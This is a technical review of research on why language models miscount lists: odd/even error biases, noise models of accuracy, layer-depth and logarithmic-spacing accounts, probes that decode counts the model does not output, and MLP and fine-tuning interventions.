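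| Model | Even minus odd lengths | Errors that were too low, common words | Most frequent errors, common words | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +40 points | 46% | 12, 14, 8 | 70% | 92% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +39 points | 92% | 12, 6, 8 | 45% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +36 points | 75% | 12, 13, 8 | 58% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 27B | +24 points | 94% | 10, 11, 12 | 38% | 46% |
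| Qwen 2.5 72B | +10 points | 11% | 13, 14, 15 | 86% | 93% |
| OLMo 2 32B | +5 points | 95% | 11, 8, 9 | 30% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −24 points | 99% | 11, 10, 12 | 43% | 54% |

Qwen 2.5 32B shows the odd-to-even error most clearly. On lists of common words, it was right every time at 10 items, 5% of the time at 11, 75% at 12, 25% at 13, 85% at 14 and never at 15, so no single length separates the lists it mostly counted correctly from those it mostly got wrong. It usually answered 12 for a list of 11 and 14 for a list of 15.

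Ait Hou and colleagues place Gemma 2 27B in the same group, but its results on common words look more like a tendency to answer 10. It was right on 75% of 10-item lists, 10% of lists with 11 or 12 items, and none of the longer lists. Its accuracy is higher on even lengths than on odd ones almost entirely because the even lengths include 10.

A favoured number also helps explain Llama's negative gap. Nearly all of Llama's errors were too low, and its most common wrong answer was 11. When the items were rare words, foreign words or random strings, it was right on 75–95% of 11-item lists but only 5–55% of 12-item lists. A quarter of OLMo's wrong answers were also 11, and its accuracy did not differ reliably between even and odd lengths. Some of these models' right answers may therefore be a favoured number that happens to match the list's length.

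Models from the same family do not always make the same errors. Llama 3.1 8B undercounts like the 70B version, but Gemma 2 9B tends to answer 11 for longer lists, which makes it more accurate at odd lengths than at even ones. Training to follow instructions widened the accuracy gap between even and odd lengths on common words from 47 points to 77 in Qwen 2.5 32B, and from 22 to 53 in the 14B model. Ait Hou and colleagues could not trace the favoured numbers to particular training data.

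Rewording the question had little effect on the pattern. Qwen 2.5 32B still had gaps of 80 to 92 points across three paraphrases, and a similar gap when asked how many arguments it would pass to a software tool. Asking the model to write out the items before answering almost eliminated the errors.

All seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 points, even though random strings split into more tokens. In one example, a list of 11 random strings took 49 tokens, while 11 common words took 11. This rules out the simple rule that more tokens make a list harder to count. It doesn't prove that tokenization never matters, because random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have outweighed any harm from the extra tokens.

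Some of the same models do much better on identical letters. Gemma 2 27B has a capacity of 21 in Dai and Fan's catalogue, but it miscounted at least three quarters of the lists of 7 to 9 common words. The separator may explain part of the difference, since Llama 3.3 70B could count 28 letters separated by commas but only 11 separated by spaces.

### Scattered records

Counting is harder still when the items are far apart in other text. Shan and colleagues tested 12 groups of open-weight models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters on their essay passages with hidden city records. They used 30 passages for each combination of passage length and number of records. In 1,000-token passages, median accuracy for direct answers fell from 100% with 3 records to 30% with 10 and 0% with 20.

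Accuracy differed widely between models, which the medians don't show. With 5 records in a passage of 1,000 tokens, Gemma-4-31B was right every time and GLM-4-9B was right 20% of the time. Longer passages lowered accuracy in most models even when the number of records stayed the same. Ministral 3 8B fell from 73% at 1,000 tokens to 17% at 20,000, and Nemotron-Nano-9B fell from 40% to 3%. Gemma-4-E4B hardly changed, from 37% to 33%.

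Where "beyond small numbers" begins therefore depends on the task and on how reliable the answers need to be. Gemma-4-26B can count 83 identical letters without reasoning, but it answered only 43% of questions correctly when there were 5 records in 20,000 tokens of text, a task that also requires finding the items. Counting capacity only requires the model's usual answer to be exact, so a user who cannot tolerate occasional errors would have to set a lower limit.

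Accuracy also falls more gradually with scattered records than with identical letters. Shan and colleagues describe the decline with a simple noise model. It assumes that the model holds an estimate of the count, that the random error in this estimate grows in proportion to the count, and that the answer is the nearest whole number. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error for one record, the chance of a right answer for $N$ records is

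$$p(N) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2N\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a separate $\sigma$ for each passage length, the formula accounts for 86% of the variation in median accuracy, and for 83% when it has to predict counts left out of the fitting. It is still only an approximation. A curve that passes through 30% at 10 records would give about 80% at 3 and 15% at 20, so the measured medians of 100% and 0% fall more steeply.

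The same formula does not fit the collapse in accuracy on identical letters. Under the formula, the count must grow about fivefold for accuracy to drop from 80% to 20%, but in Dai and Fan's rescans the drop occurred over a range of counts about a tenth as wide as the capacity. Noise could explain this only if it rose suddenly near the limit or if a second process failed there.

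## Whether large counts blur inside the model

One possible reason models miscount long lists is that their internal count becomes less exact as it grows, so that the representations of 47 and 48 are similar while those of 4 and 5 are distinct. Researchers have proposed two causes. One is that larger counts need more layers, and the counter fails when the network runs out of them. The other is that the network can represent large counts, but the vectors for neighbouring counts are too close together to tell apart.

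### Larger numbers appear in later layers

The depth account comes from a variation on CountScope, the patching tool of Hasani and colleagues. They copied an item's vectors into a placeholder in the test prompt only up to a chosen layer, rather than at every layer, and let the model compute the rest. From that layer on, the placeholder has no list to attend to, so its vector must already contain whatever the model needs to give the right number. As they raised the cut-off from about layer 5 to about layer 16 of 28, the numbers from 1 to 9 became readable one after another. A related model that reads images gave a similar result.

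Hasani and colleagues saw the same order when they projected the vectors onto the two directions of greatest variance. Small counts formed separate clusters in early layers, and larger counts did so only in deeper ones. They conclude that depth fundamentally limits counting, and suggest that this may explain why models struggle with long lists.

In images with 10 to 20 objects, drawing lines that divided each image into four regions raised the accuracy of direct answers from 10.0% to 50.4%. Written reasoning without the lines reached only 15.3%. The network had the same number of layers, but no region held many objects, so no single count had to go very high. This fits the explanation that the number of layers limits how high the model can count, but it also fits any other explanation in which small counts are easier.

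### Do deeper models count further?

In the layer-by-layer result, eight further numbers appeared over eleven layers, or about 1.4 layers per number. If that rate continued, a 28-layer model would run out of layers at about 18 items. Counting to the median capacity of 50 would take about 72 layers, and counting to the highest measured capacity, 627, would take almost 870.

Dai and Fan give both the number of layers and the counting capacity for six open-weight models, so the two can be compared. The capacities are for counting repeated "a"s separated by commas.

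| Model | Layers | Limit at 1.4 layers per number | Measured capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 15 | 36 |
| gemma-4-26b | 30 | 19 | 75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 24 | 48 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 40 | 26 | 42 |
| muse-glimmer-30b | 52 | 35 | 54 |
| llama-3.3-70b | 80 | 56 | 32 |

Five of the six models count well past the projected limit, and the deepest model has the lowest capacity. The rank correlation between number of layers and capacity is −0.26, but with only six models this is no evidence that depth helps or hurts.

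Capacity also varies widely at a fixed depth. gpt-oss-120b, which has 36 layers, counted 122 letters when they were separated by vertical bars but only 20 when they were separated by spaces. The capacity of gpt-oss-20b ranged from 5 with section signs to 52 with the Greek letter alpha. Results for small networks are further evidence against the idea that each item takes a fixed amount of depth to count. Chang and Bisk's four-layer transformers counted rows of 50 letters without error, and proofs about idealized transformers need only one layer.

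The window transplants suggest that pretrained models, too, have information about fairly large counts early. In models with 24, 30 and 36 layers, the transplants worked only when they started by layer 8 or 9, so the window already holds usable count information by then. In gemma-4-26b, this held for lists of at least twelve items, but in Qwen2.5-7B the number 9 became readable only around layer 16.

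### Why the numbers might appear in order anyway

CountScope detects a number only once the copied vector can change the model's answer, which may happen well after the model has computed the number. The test prompt contains one item, so its normal answer is 1. If the count signal is present early but grows stronger from layer to layer, a weak signal might be enough to move the answer to 2 or 3 but not to 9. Smaller numbers would then be detected in earlier layers than larger ones, even if the model had counted all nine items at the same depth.

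Hasani and colleagues' scaling leaves this possibility open. They divided each number's probabilities by that number's own maximum, so the results show when each number approaches its peak but not how high the peak is. Copying vectors from written numerals, which require no counting, would be a useful control. If "nine" still became readable later than "two", the order would come from the readout. Dai and Fan ran a comparable control at the answer position, where numbers that the model had copied or looked up also took effect only in late layers.

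Defenders of the depth account could reply that larger counts need more layers, but fewer than one per item, because a layer can combine partial counts from many positions at once. If each round of combining doubled the length of the stretch counted, 9 items would take four rounds and 627 would take ten. This would fit both the order in which the numbers appeared and capacities in the hundreds. Recognizing the items and producing the answer also use layers, and an unfamiliar separator might leave fewer for counting.

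They could also object that the six models in the table differ in much more than depth. Models from one family make a fairer comparison, and in tests of Qwen 2.5 by Ait Hou and colleagues, accuracy on lists of common words instead rose with the number of layers, from 58% in the 14B model to 70% in the 32B model and 86% in the 72B model. But the larger models also have wider vectors and more parameters, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of depth.

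The doubling version is more plausible, but it no longer explains the failures. If ten rounds are enough to count hundreds of items, a network with 80 layers should not lose count at 32, so something else must be going wrong. Researchers could still test the idea by repeating the cut-off experiment on lists of 20 and 40 items, or by training otherwise identical models with different numbers of layers.

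### Neighbouring large counts lie closer together

The evidence for the spacing account is more direct. At layer 22 of Qwen2.5-7B, Hasani and colleagues found a pattern resembling a logarithmic scale, with the vectors for higher counts closer together and more similar in direction. On an exact logarithmic scale, the distance between neighbouring counts is

$$\ln(n+1) - \ln n \approx \frac{1}{n},$$

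which is 0.29 between 3 and 4 but only 0.03 between 30 and 31.

Counts can remain distinguishable even when they are more closely spaced. In these lists of up to nine identical items, CountScope's reading at the eighth comma was 9, with a probability of 1.00. At the ninth item, the correct 9 had a probability of 0.84, followed by 1 with 0.08, while 8 had only 0.02, so the errors do not look like confusion between neighbouring counts. Since 1 is the test prompt's normal answer, the copied vector probably failed to override it in some cases.

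Shan and colleagues measured both the spacing and the spread of the vectors, using the answer position in passages with 1 to 10 scattered records. For each pair of neighbouring counts, they drew a line through the two average vectors and compared the scatter along it with the distance between the averages:

$$\eta_n = \frac{\text{spread of individual vectors around their averages}}{\text{distance between the averages for } n \text{ and } n+1}$$

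Telling $n$ from $n+1$ gets harder as this relative noise grows. Between the lowest and highest counts, the relative noise rose about 7.9-fold in Qwen3-8B (95% interval 4.8 to 13.6) and 8.6-fold in Gemma-4-E4B (4.4 to 14.7). These estimates are rough, but both intervals are well above 1.

Most of the rise came from the shrinking distance between neighbouring averages, which fell to 6% of its low-count size in Qwen and 11% in Gemma. The spread changed far less, falling to 65% of its low-count size in Qwen and growing to 125% in Gemma.

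This could also explain the noise formula that Shan and colleagues fitted to accuracy on scattered records. If the spread stays constant while the spacing shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the error measured in items grows in proportion to $n$, as the formula assumes. But the spacing might shrink because the attention heads miss some of the records in a crowded passage. Passages with nine and ten records would then produce similar vectors at the answer position because the model has gathered similar evidence from both. The errors would come from failing to collect the records, even if the model could represent 9 and 10 distinctly.

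Larger models show compression as well. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra studied two models with about 30 billion parameters and found that the average vectors for neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring low counts. Small counts followed clean, well-separated paths through the network, while large ones were compressed, spread over more dimensions and became unstable near the output. A linear probe could still recover the count when the model's answer was wrong.

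### A good probe score with the wrong integer

A small example shows how a probe with a high $R^2$ can miss the exact count every time. Suppose that it makes these predictions for ten lists:

| True count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| Rounded | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 9 |

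Every rounded prediction is wrong. But $R^2$ compares the squared errors with the variance of the true counts. Each prediction is off by 0.8, so the mean squared error is 0.64, and the variance of the numbers 1 to 10 is 8.25:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.64}{8.25} \approx 0.92$$

The probe's $R^2$ also rises when the range of counts is wider, even if its errors stay the same size. If the same probe were off by 0.8 on every count from 1 to 100, its $R^2$ would be 0.999, but rounding its output would never give the right count.

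This explains why the probe that Shan and colleagues fitted at the records scored well, with $R^2$ values of 0.910 in Qwen and 0.827 in Gemma, while the nearest average vector gave the right running count only 46% and 40% of the time (chance would be 10%). If the probe's errors followed a bell curve, rounding its output would give the exact count in about 50% and 38% of cases, so the two measures agree quite well.

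The 46% and 40% are averages over all ten running counts, so they show that the counts overlap, but not that the overlap gets worse as the count rises. The evidence that it gets worse comes from the answer position. The nearest-average method is also fairly crude, and a better decoder might separate the counts more accurately.

Counts overlap much less on short lists of words. Ait Hou and colleagues rounded a probe's prediction at the last layer and got the exact length of 92% to 98% of lists with 3 to 15 items, while the seven models themselves answered only 30% to 89% correctly. Blurring can hardly explain most of those errors.

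### What the count signal does past the capacity

If a count blurs gradually, readings beyond a model's capacity should become less exact or level off. Dai and Fan tested this in their six open-weight models. They fitted linear readouts to the vector at the last prompt token, at four depths, using only lists within each model's capacity. They then applied the readouts to longer lists. Within capacity, the reading goes up by about one for each extra item. The slopes below are for lists up to 20% longer than the capacity.

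| Depth | Change in the reading per extra item |
|---|---|
| About a quarter of the way through | 0.32 to 0.51 in five models, 0.06 in gpt-oss-20b |
| About halfway and three quarters | Below 0.4 at both depths in three models, negative at one or both in the other three |
| Last layer | −0.33 to −1.69 in all six models |

The early layers still respond to extra items, but less than before. At the last layer, longer lists give lower readings. For lists up to 25% over capacity, no readout gave the exact count more than 11% of the time, and the models' own answers were right more often. Dai and Fan call this latent-space collapse. They think the early layers keep a signal of the count's size, but the later layers no longer turn it into an exact answer.

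The reduced slope is weaker evidence of lost information than it seems, because the readouts were never fitted to lists that long. If a point moves around a circle at a steady speed, a readout of its height alone will rise more slowly near the top and then fall, even though every position on the circle is distinct. Count vectors follow curves too, and Ait Hou and colleagues found that their probes also failed outside the range of lengths used to fit them. Fitting a new readout to lists beyond the capacity would show whether the counts there are still distinct.

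The reversal is hard to explain by blurring alone. Overlapping vectors would scatter the readings and compressed spacing would flatten the trend, but neither would make the readings fall by up to 1.69 for each added item.

A change in how the model encodes the number is a more likely cause. Even for lists within the capacity, which the models usually counted correctly, the rounded readout was exact 20 to 50 percentage points less often at the last layer than at the first one probed. In early layers, a decoder trained to read the count's last digit often gave a neighbouring digit, as expected if the vector held a smooth quantity. In the second half of the network, it identified the digit correctly 61% to 85% of the time in three models and 33% to 42% in the two gpt-oss models, compared with at most 22% for shuffled labels. The later layers seem to convert the quantity into something closer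 to written digits, which a linear readout of quantity would measure poorly. However, these digit features were only correlated with the count, and editing them mostly left the answer unchanged.

Interventions at the items also stopped working past the capacity. In the three models where shifting the running count at every item had moved the answer, the answer now moved by at most 0.1 for each item of shift. Dai and Fan then compressed the running counts of an overlong list so that its last item carried a number the model could normally handle. Only gemma-4-26b gave the compressed number as its answer. The edit's failure in the two gpt-oss models suggests that their problem is not only that large counts lie too close together. But the edit may have missed part of the signal, because these models' answers had followed the earlier shifts only partway.

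### Gradual blur and sudden failure

If the model spaced counts logarithmically, accuracy would decline as slowly as the noise formula predicts, which does not fit the collapse on identical letters. Accuracy would fall faster if the model counted by a reference token's share of attention, but the count would still have to more than double for accuracy to drop from 80% to 20%. For that drop to happen within a range of counts one-tenth as wide as the capacity, the error would have to grow with about the seventeenth power of the count.

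Random noise may be the wrong explanation for errors on these lists, because a row of 47 a's is a single fixed prompt, with no variation between passages to blur the count. But if the readout instead had a fixed resolution on a logarithmic scale, accuracy would also fall much more gradually than the measured collapse. A readout that could separate every pair of neighbouring counts up to 50 would merge counts into pairs at about 100, and a model that always chose one number from each pair would still be right half the time.

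The spacing account therefore works better for scattered records, where accuracy declines gradually and the measured vectors move closer together. For identical letters, compression may reduce the margin for error, but something else must cause the sudden drop in accuracy. Bai and Mehrotra attribute some of the errors to MLPs in the late layers. Suppressing some of these MLPs improved accuracy on high counts by up to 20% without reducing it on low ones, so at least some of the information needed for a correct answer must have reached those layers.

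## Counts that a probe can read but the model does not say

A model might count a list correctly and still give the wrong number because something goes wrong between the count and the output. Venkatesh, Garcia, and Ait Hou and colleagues all favour this explanation for at least some models because a probe can recover the right number when the model's answer is wrong. They also assume that this number is a count of the items, not another quantity that rises with the count, and that the model could use it to answer. If all of this is true, better counting inside the network would not help.

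### The right number behind a wrong answer

Of Venkatesh's five small models, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B could count ten apples separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. The wrong answers hardly depended on the length of the list. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples. Newer models of similar size do better. In *The Position Curse* (2026), the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gave the right length for 78% of lists of up to 20 items.

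A probe on the last token's vector recovered the number of apples in all five models. In the three that answered incorrectly, its $R^2$ was between 0.95 and 0.997 at the layers where the wrong answer formed. In the two that answered correctly, it fell to 0.86 and 0.84 by the last layer. A high $R^2$ therefore does not predict which models will answer correctly.

Garcia used passages that mention an animal one to nine times among similar animals. A probe on Qwen3-8B, with its predictions rounded to the nearest whole number, gave the exact count for 98.7% of the test passages. The model itself was right 13.7% of the time when Garcia let it choose only among the digits 1 to 9, slightly above the 11.1% expected from guessing. Probes also scored above 0.99 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Mistral-7B and the much smaller Pythia-410M. But on grade-school word problems, the same kind of probe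 recovered almost nothing ($R^2$ of at most 0.06), so a linear probe does not just compute the answer itself.

In the widest comparison of right and wrong answers, Ait Hou and colleagues tested seven models on 520 lists of common words, 40 at each length from 3 to 15. Their probe recovered the true length of 85% to 96% of the lists that each model had miscounted. Always guessing the most common length among those lists would have been right 11% to 26% of the time. Qwen 2.5 32B miscounted every 15-item list, but the probe was right on 93% of them.

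They also fitted a probe to the number each model gave. On the miscounted lists, this probe succeeded only 40% to 76% of the time, so the true count was easier to recover than the model's own answer. That seems to favour the delivery view, but it also raises a doubt about the method. The final vector at the answer position determines the next token, so a better probe should find the model's answer there every time. The doubt is weaker for Qwen and Gemma, because they write 12 as two tokens and this vector determines only the first. But Llama writes 12 as a single token, and the probe still missed about a quarter of its wrong answers. How easily this type of probe recovers a number is evidently not a good guide to what the output layer uses.

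### Count or length

Both probes may have measured length instead of count, because the two can't be separated in Venkatesh's thirteen prompts or in the lists that Ait Hou and colleagues probed, where each common word is also one token.

Venkatesh's results by layer fit this possibility. Before the first layer, the vector at the last token is the same for every prompt, because all the prompts end in the same token. The best a probe can do for each of the thirteen prompts is to predict the average of the other twelve. Its error is then 13/12 of that prompt's distance from the overall average, which gives

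$$R^2 = 1 - \left(\tfrac{13}{12}\right)^2 \approx -0.17,$$

exactly the score that Venkatesh reports. In Llama-3.2-1B, the score rose above 0.99 after a single layer. One round of attention is enough to produce a signal that varies with length, such as the falling share of attention that goes to a start token. It is less obvious that one layer could count apples.

The probe's average error in that model, around layers 8 to 11, was 0.09 to 0.25 items for repeated apples and 0.29 to 0.52 for lists of different words. Venkatesh concludes that the model encodes the count more precisely for repeated apples, even though it answers wrongly there. A simpler explanation is that the apple prompts differ only in length, while the lists of different words also differ in content, which makes any quantity harder to measure.

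If every item is one token, the count is the length minus a constant. To get the count from the length, the model would still have to work out where the list starts, what the constant is and whether all the items qualify. Those steps are part of counting, so a model that fails at them has not finished its count, even though a defender of the delivery view could argue that length is all it needs here.

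Dai and Fan avoid this problem with mixed lists, from which they could read the number of targets and the total length separately. In their six models, the readout had an $R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.99 for the number of targets and 0.37 to 1.00 for length. But the rounded readout for targets matched the actual number in only 19% to 29% of trials, compared with 69% to 96% on lists of identical items.

The probe's readout came within one item of the correct count in 43% to 86% of trials, beating the model's answer in four of the six models. For the exact number, the readout beat the model's answer in three models, by 3 to 16 percentage points, and did worse in the other three. Once length could no longer be used to infer the count, the probe recovered little or no information about the exact count that was missing from the model's answers.

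Garcia's passages are better evidence for a real count because the number of cats varies separately from the passage's length and the number of other animals, so the probe's success cannot come from length alone. Garcia's test was probably easier than Dai and Fan's, since the counts went no higher than nine and the probe learned from 800 passages all built from the same patterns. Garcia's best-known score, an $R^2$ of 0.997, comes from an average over all the positions where the animal appears. No single position in the model holds that average, and computing it requires knowing those positions. But the probe still scored 0.993 at the last token.

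The direction these probes use to read the count depends on the kind of text. Garcia fitted separate probes to the artificial passages and to more natural ones, and the probes' directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.114.

Probes also fail on lengths beyond those in their training data. Ait Hou and colleagues trained one on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. It predicted about 9.9 for every list and was never exact at any of the four layers they examined. When they trained on all lengths except one, the probe recovered the missing length more than 70% of the time for lengths of 11 to 14, so it could interpolate between known lengths. The vectors may still contain information about longer lists, but the probe's mapping from vectors to numbers comes partly from the researchers' labelled examples rather than from the model.

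### Information that is present but unused

Information is decodable if some function of the model's vectors recovers it, but the model uses that information only if changing it would change the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) illustrates the difference with counting in images. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a 12-layer transformer until it counted one to ten black shapes without error, then compared probes with activation patching at each layer.

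In the last layers, a probe on a single image patch that contained a shape recovered the total number of shapes more than 90% of the time, but replacing that patch's vector with one from an image with a different total did not change the answer. Probes on these patches did much worse in the middle layers, even though moving one shape's vector there from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. A probe could also decode the total by the middle layers at the position from which this model's answer is read, but patching that position affected the answer only near the last layer.

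Huang and Chang suggest that attention no longer carries information from the patches to the answer by the last layers. Redundancy could also contribute, since many patches carry the total at that depth and replacing one may not change the answer. Either way, a probe could score highly at a place that no longer affects the answer.

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses what a probe finds. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the researcher removes the component of a vector $h$ that lies along the probe's direction $w$,

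$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w,$$

and measures how the model's behaviour changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full test. The model must contain the information and must do worse without it. The damage must exceed that from removing an equal amount of random information, and adding the information back must bring performance close to its original level. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the work that introduced amnesic probing found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the information matters for the task.

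The count directions that probes find have not passed this test. In Dai and Fan's models, removing the probe's direction from the answer vector changed none of the answers. Removal is not very informative when the model's answer is already wrong, because there is no correct answer to disrupt. A better test is to strengthen or correct the count and see whether the answer improves. Ait Hou and colleagues tried this by shifting the vector until the probe's reading equalled the true count, and reported no effect.

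The edits may have failed because of the probe rather than the model. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that ordinary least-squares probes can decode a quantity well and still give a direction that is useless for interventions. Sampling noise is one cause, because it gives even an unused direction a small correlation with the target, but the problem remained in a small transformer even when the researchers fitted the probe to every possible input. The paper recommends regularisation, a penalty on large probe weights, and choosing the penalty strength that makes interventions work best. Ait Hou and colleagues used a fixed penalty strength, so a better direction might have worked. The high probe scores and failed edits therefore leave open whether the models use the count.

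### Removing the late MLP

Some evidence that models have the right count but fail to output it comes from tracing where the wrong number arises. Venkatesh applied the logit lens before and after the attention and MLP halves of each layer and traced the wrong answers to MLPs about 85% to 93% of the way through the network. In Llama-3.2-1B, the MLP in layer 14 changes the top-ranked number from 12 to 8.

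Venkatesh describes this as overwriting a correctly encoded count. But the number that the MLP replaces is also wrong, and 12 leads for every tested list of 8 to 15 apples. The description fits Llama-3.2-3B better, where the MLP in layer 26 changes the leading number from 10 to 14 for ten apples. However, 10 also leads for 11 and 12 apples, and the same MLP corrects the leading number from 6 to 7 for seven apples.

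If an MLP were all that kept a correct count from the output, removing it should restore the right answer. Venkatesh set the MLP's output to zero and, in the 3B model, also replaced it with its average over prompts with different words. The models then gave these answers:

| Number of apples | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, unchanged | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
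| Llama-3.2-1B, layer-14 MLP zeroed | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer-26 MLP zeroed | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer-26 MLP averaged | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

In the 1B model, zeroing the MLP corrected no wrong answers and made the only right answer wrong. The unchanged 3B model answers 14 for ten apples and for somewhat longer lists, and zeroing its MLP corrected none of the lists of ten or more. Substituting an average instead gave the right answer for 9 and 11 apples, but the average may have helped produce the 11, because it comes from prompts with different words, and this model answers 11 when it counts ten different words.

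The 3B model's MLP does push towards the wrong answer, since both changes raised the score of the right number relative to the wrong one at every length. But even without the MLP, the model still gives a wrong answer for most of the longer lists. The evidence is also thin because Venkatesh tested only one prompt per condition, and repeating it with ten random seeds adds nothing when the model always picks the most probable token. The paper gives conflicting results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, reporting in one place that commas restore the right answer and in another that they don't.

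In a larger test, Ait Hou and colleagues made models begin their answers with "1" for lists of 11, 13 and 15 items, then used the logit lens on the second digit. In Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B and in Gemma 2 27B, the correct digit ranked highest in the middle of the network, and a wrong digit overtook it only near the end. Datta and colleagues report a similar late change when models count letters. This is better evidence than a regression probe provides, because the lens finds the correct number midway using the model's own output layer.

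To test whether late MLPs cause the change, they replaced the output $m$ of one MLP with $-\tfrac{1}{2}m$. They chose the best layer on half of the miscounted odd-length lists and measured the effect on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits.

| Model | Share of the errors corrected |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 25% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 28% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5.5% |

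Splitting the lists mattered because a first test, which used only eight errors and chose the best layer after the fact, had suggested success rates of 75% for Qwen 2.5 32B and about 69% for Gemma. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the intervention corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong. Adjusting the strength of one late MLP in that model raised accuracy on even lengths from 75.5% to 86.5% but lowered it on odd lengths from 65.3% to 58.1%. These MLPs seem to affect which numbers Qwen tends to give, and changing them replaces one bias with another. Gemma makes many of the same errors, but adjusting its late MLPs barely changes its answers, so these MLPs cannot be a common cause of the errors.

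### Count directions and digit rows

Garcia's explanation is that the count lies in a direction the output layer does not read, not that a component overwrites it. Information perpendicular to a digit's row in the output layer has no effect on that digit's score. Garcia measured the cosine between the probe's direction and the rows for number tokens, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. Its absolute value averaged 0.016 and was at most 0.032 at every layer.

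In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. For random directions in $d$ dimensions, the expected absolute cosine is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}},$$

or 0.012 for the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3-8B. Garcia's own comparison found that the count direction was no closer to the digit rows than chance would predict. The result therefore shows no special misalignment, only the lack of any alignment.

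Garcia replies that the information a model outputs is better aligned with the output rows. A probe for the token the model was about to produce had a cosine of 0.115 with those rows, compared with 0.035 for a probe for the count in the same test. On a multiple-choice benchmark where the model answered 70% of questions correctly, the cosines with the rows for A, B, C and D ranged from 0.31 to 0.48.

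It is less clear that good counting requires a high cosine. Suppose the final vector contains the count $n$ along one direction, and the output layer gives each digit $k$ the score

$$s_k = kn - \frac{k^2}{2} = \frac{n^2}{2} - \frac{(n-k)^2}{2}.$$

Then $k = n$ always scores highest. This only requires the rows' alignment with the count direction to increase steadily from digit 1 to digit 9, and the alignment can be weak if the count signal is strong. The average absolute cosine doesn't show whether the alignment increases steadily. The digit rows are also similar to one another, with an average cosine of 0.735, so small differences between them decide which digit scores highest.

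Two of Garcia's own results suggest that the cosine does not explain the errors. On more natural passages, such as "In the park, I saw ...", Qwen3-8B gave the right count 88.7% of the time, yet the average cosine was 0.015, about the same as before. Garcia could answer that the model was allowed up to 15 tokens in that test, so it did not have to produce the digit in one step. In the second result, which does not have this complication, fine-tuning the digit rows on counting examples raised accuracy from 24.5% to 51.5%, while the cosine rose only from 0.007 to 0.028, still within the range Garcia calls nearly orthogonal.

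### Repairing nine rows

To test the explanation, Garcia retrained only Qwen3-8B's rows for the digits 1 to 9, which contain 36,864 weights. Garcia also fine-tuned the attention layers with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to existing weights. The table shows accuracy when the model could choose only among nine digits, when it could choose any next token, and when it wrote freely.

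| Version of Qwen3-8B | Nine digits only | Any next token | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Nine digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention fine-tuned | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |
| Probe's number forced into the answer | 98.7% | not tested | 72.4% |

The nine-row repair amounts to training another linear probe and installing it in the output layer, because each row is a linear function of the final vector and is fitted to passages with known counts. Its success confirms that the count can be decoded from that vector, but not that the original model had the count in a form it could output. The repaired model was at least 92% accurate for counts of 1 and 2, but only 31% accurate for a count of 7.

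In free generation, the model with repaired digit rows still started its answers with text such as "Let's see, I need to count" and did not reach a digit within the limit, so it was never right. When Garcia blocked all tokens except digits, accuracy returned to 59.2%.

The same problem affects the unchanged model, which makes its baseline hard to interpret. Its accuracy in free generation ranges from 0.1% to 38.8% across Garcia's experiments, depending on the wording of the prompt and the number of tokens allowed. Its accuracy was 0.0% when any next token was allowed, because a space, line break or other non-digit always scored higher than every digit. Tripling the length of the digit rows without changing their directions raised this accuracy to 26.5%. Some of the apparent counting failure is therefore a failure to answer immediately with a number, but not all of it, since the model still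 chose poorly when only digits were available.

### Fine-tuning may teach a new route

The attention fine-tuning is more impressive because it works in free generation. The 83.1% is an average over five runs on a mixture of animal counting, letter counting and addition. Accuracy on animal counting alone was 94.5% to 97.0%. Garcia changed about 7.7 million parameters, the weights that determine what each position attends to and what information it passes on, and concludes that this corrected how the count reaches the output.

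The main evidence is that fine-tuning left the early count direction as unrelated to the output layer's digit rows as before, but raised the correct digit's median rank among all tokens at the last layer from about 56,000th to first. However, the probe's $R^2$ at the last layer also rose, from 0.974 to 0.998, so the later representation of the count had become more accurate too. Fine-tuning in all 36 layers on passages with known answers could have taught the model to count better as well as to report its count.

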